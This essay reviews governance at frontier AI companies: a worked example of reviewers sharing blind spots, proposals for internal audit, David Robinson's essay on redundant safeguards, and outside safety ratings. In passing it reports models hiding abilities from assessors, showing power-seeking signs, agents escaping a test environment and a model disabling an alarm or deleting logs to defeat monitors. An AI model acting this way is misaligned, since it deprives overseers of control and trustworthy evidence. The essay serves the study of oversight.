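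Now suppose the second reviewer shares the first one's blind spots on 10 of the 20 missed flaws. The second reviewer then misses all 10 of those and 30% of the other 10, or 3. This leaves 13 flaws undetected, more than twice as many as before, although the second reviewer is just as good at finding flaws outside the shared blind spots.

The number of flaws left is 20 × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*), where *s* is the share of missed flaws that fall in a common blind spot and *m* is the second reviewer's miss rate on the rest.

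| Second reviewer | *s* | *m* | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors, good | 0 | 30% | 6 |
| Unrelated errors, mediocre | 0 | 50% | 10 |
| Unrelated errors, poor | 0 | 65% | 13 |
| Half the same blind spots, good | 50% | 30% | 13 |
| Half the same blind spots, otherwise perfect | 50% | 0% | 10 |

A poor reviewer with none of the company staff's blind spots therefore does as well as a good reviewer who shares half of them. This is one reason to bring in outside reviewers, even if they know the model less well than the staff do.

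Separate reporting lines alone do not keep reviewers from sharing blind spots. An auditor who answers only to the board but relies on the same biology tests as the first reviewer will miss whatever those tests miss. The gap in Anthropic's filters, which lasted eleven months, was a blind spot of this kind.

The figures are only illustrative, and no company knows how many flaws its reviewers have missed. Some flaws are hard for everyone to find, so reviewers' errors are usually related in practice. The example also assumes that the company fixes each flaw a reviewer reports. If a manager ignores the second reviewer's findings, all 20 remain.

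### The proposal for internal audit

Schuett argues that frontier AI companies need an internal audit function. Directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may be tempted to tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large a risk is, while the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that assessment, for instance by pointing out flaws in the method behind it.

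The auditors would examine how the company assesses risk. If it had never tested a model for some dangerous ability, they could ask how it chose its tests and compare them with those of other developers. They could try to predict later results from early ones, to learn how far the tests can be trusted outside the laboratory. They could sit in on discussions of results and challenge interpretations that favoured launching the model. Auditors with enough technical skill might also test whether a model hides its abilities from its assessors.

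Auditors would also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Staff have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are adequate, because pausing development would be very expensive. Schuett worries that staff might follow the rules only superficially, and suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read internal documents to find out.

Employees could also take concerns to auditors. In Schuett's example, an engineer believes that a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to dismiss the engineer. An auditor could take the matter to the board without sensitive information leaving the company. This might have been useful to the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. Joshua Achiam, the company's former chief futurist, argued that the kind of information involved was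 crucial to judging the dismissals, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). An internal auditor could have examined that information without publishing it.

One objection Schuett acknowledges is that audits create friction. Finding a flaw in the risk assessment of a model such as GPT-4 might have delayed its release by weeks or months. Schuett thinks such a delay could benefit the company, since a rushed release can be costly. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But that loss came from an embarrassing error, and investors may not punish a company for a risk that never materialises.

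Senior managers can also influence auditors informally, whatever the formal reporting lines. Schuett proposes supplementing internal audit with outside auditors, independent red teams and ethics boards. This helps only if the outsiders bring different evidence. A board that receives many unrelated reports may also stop reading them closely, so Schuett wants the reviewers to use the same terms and thresholds and, where appropriate, to write a joint report. That would make the findings easier for directors to read, but reviewers who agree on a common threat model may all miss the same risks.

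The hardest problem may be finding suitable auditors, because few candidates understand both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett proposes hiring some from each field and training them in the other. They would also lack a settled standard to audit against.

Gomez and colleagues examine how a company could set up an audit function. An in-house team is safest for confidential information but may lack independence, while a fully outsourced team offers more independence but less protection for that information. They favour a mixed arrangement in which an in-house head of audit brings in outside specialists. The head could see the most sensitive material, while each specialist would see only what a particular audit required.

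With a major release about every 110 days, a company that held one full audit a year could launch three models between audits, but auditing everything continuously would burden the staff whose time is scarcest. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest auditing different subjects at different frequencies, which fits their finding that checks on governance stay current longest.

The evidence for internal audit in other industries is encouraging but indirect. Schuett cites studies that associate it with stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and improved financial performance. These studies do not show that auditors would notice a flawed biology test. Auditors are more likely to help with organisational failures, such as a warning that went to the wrong team or a rule that nobody applied.

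Judging from public information, no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit function when Schuett wrote the article. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, so Anthropic and OpenAI, which both plan to sell shares to the public, will probably have it soon if they do not already. It may well start with the accounts. For it to cover catastrophic risk too, the board would have to add the subject to the audit plan and pay for people who understand it.

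### David Robinson's essay on redundancy and culture

On 3 October 2026, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic explaining why he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). 爱范儿 reports that he also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve launches.

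Robinson blames OpenAI's approach to safety more than its rules. He praises his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but argues that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and deals with safety in the same way. People used to solving every problem they meet expect to solve the next one too, and short deadlines encourage them to fix faults as they appear. In Il Post's account, Robinson argues that this method guarantees occasional failures, which do more damage as models become more capable. If people permanently lost control of a model, they would have no chance to learn from the mistake.

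He wants AI laboratories to work more like nuclear power stations, where several safeguards can each do the same job, so if a part breaks or somebody presses the wrong button, another prevents a meltdown. He says he never had a colleague at OpenAI with safety experience from another industry, such as nuclear power, finance or airports.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). The monitoring it introduced in August supports this. But the reply does not address Robinson's main complaint, because a company that strengthens its safeguards after each failure can still be relying on trial and error. A week after the essay appeared, Robinson repeated in an NPR interview that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson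 warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

OpenAI's own rules support part of his argument. Version 2 of the framework, whose drafting Robinson led, already calls for "multiple defensive barriers" in security and for more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure. Yet agents got out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026, which suggests that staff did not apply the principle behind these rules thoroughly to internal testing.

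Redundant safeguards can also share blind spots. Two monitors that read the same log both fail if a model deletes it. In the training exercise that Robinson described, a person caught the model after it had disabled the alarm. This second safeguard worked because it was a different kind from the first.

The comparison with nuclear power is limited because engineers know in detail how a reactor can melt down, while AI companies are still discovering what their models can do. Some trial and error is unavoidable, since a company that waited until it understood every possible failure might never train another model. Robinson's argument is more persuasive about where the trials take place. Researchers can learn from an unexpected action in a properly isolated test with little harm to anyone else, whereas a similar action on the open internet can harm people who never agreed to take part.

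Some readers responded that people who leave AI companies with public warnings should disclose how much equity they held and sold. The request is fair, but it has little bearing on whether Robinson is right about redundancy, and employees who stay usually have a financial interest too. Robinson wrote that he perhaps should have stayed and fought to change the company's structure and culture. He said he and his colleagues were in such a rush that they rarely had time to consider large changes, let alone make them.

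Under that explanation, an overworked dedicated team that covers every subject may have no more time to look for connections than several overworked separate owners do. Under either design, OpenAI could cheaply test Robinson's advice by hiring a few experienced people from nuclear safety or aviation.

### Outside ratings

Two nonprofit organisations, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, publish comparative ratings of AI companies. SaferAI scores the quality of their risk management as a percentage. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI researchers also produced Stelling and colleagues' study of twelve companies' safety frameworks, so the study's scores and SaferAI's ratings do not independently confirm each other.

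The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of outside experts to give each company letter grades in several areas, including governance and accountability. In its winter 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind received a C. No other company scored above a D. In the summer 2026 index, xAI failed and fell behind Meta.

Both ratings place Anthropic and OpenAI at the top of a weak field, but neither is a good measure of how a company behaves when a launch is at stake. A company could improve its score from Stelling and colleagues by wording its documents better, without changing its practices. The institute's experts consider a wider range of evidence, but their letter grades depend on how they weigh it, and much of it comes from the companies. A company that discloses its failures gives the graders more to criticise, even if it is no worse than one that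 does not disclose them.

Both organisations also campaign for stricter control of AI, and their criteria reflect a view of what a responsible company should do. This does not make their scores wrong. Their overall scores also combine matters a reader may want to judge separately, so a company could earn a respectable grade for its published research and whistleblowing policy even if nobody outside it knew who had approved its latest model.

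The scores can also be out of date. SaferAI published its 2025 scores a year before OpenAI divided its Preparedness work by subject and before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready. Even a newer index can become outdated quickly if a company reorganises.
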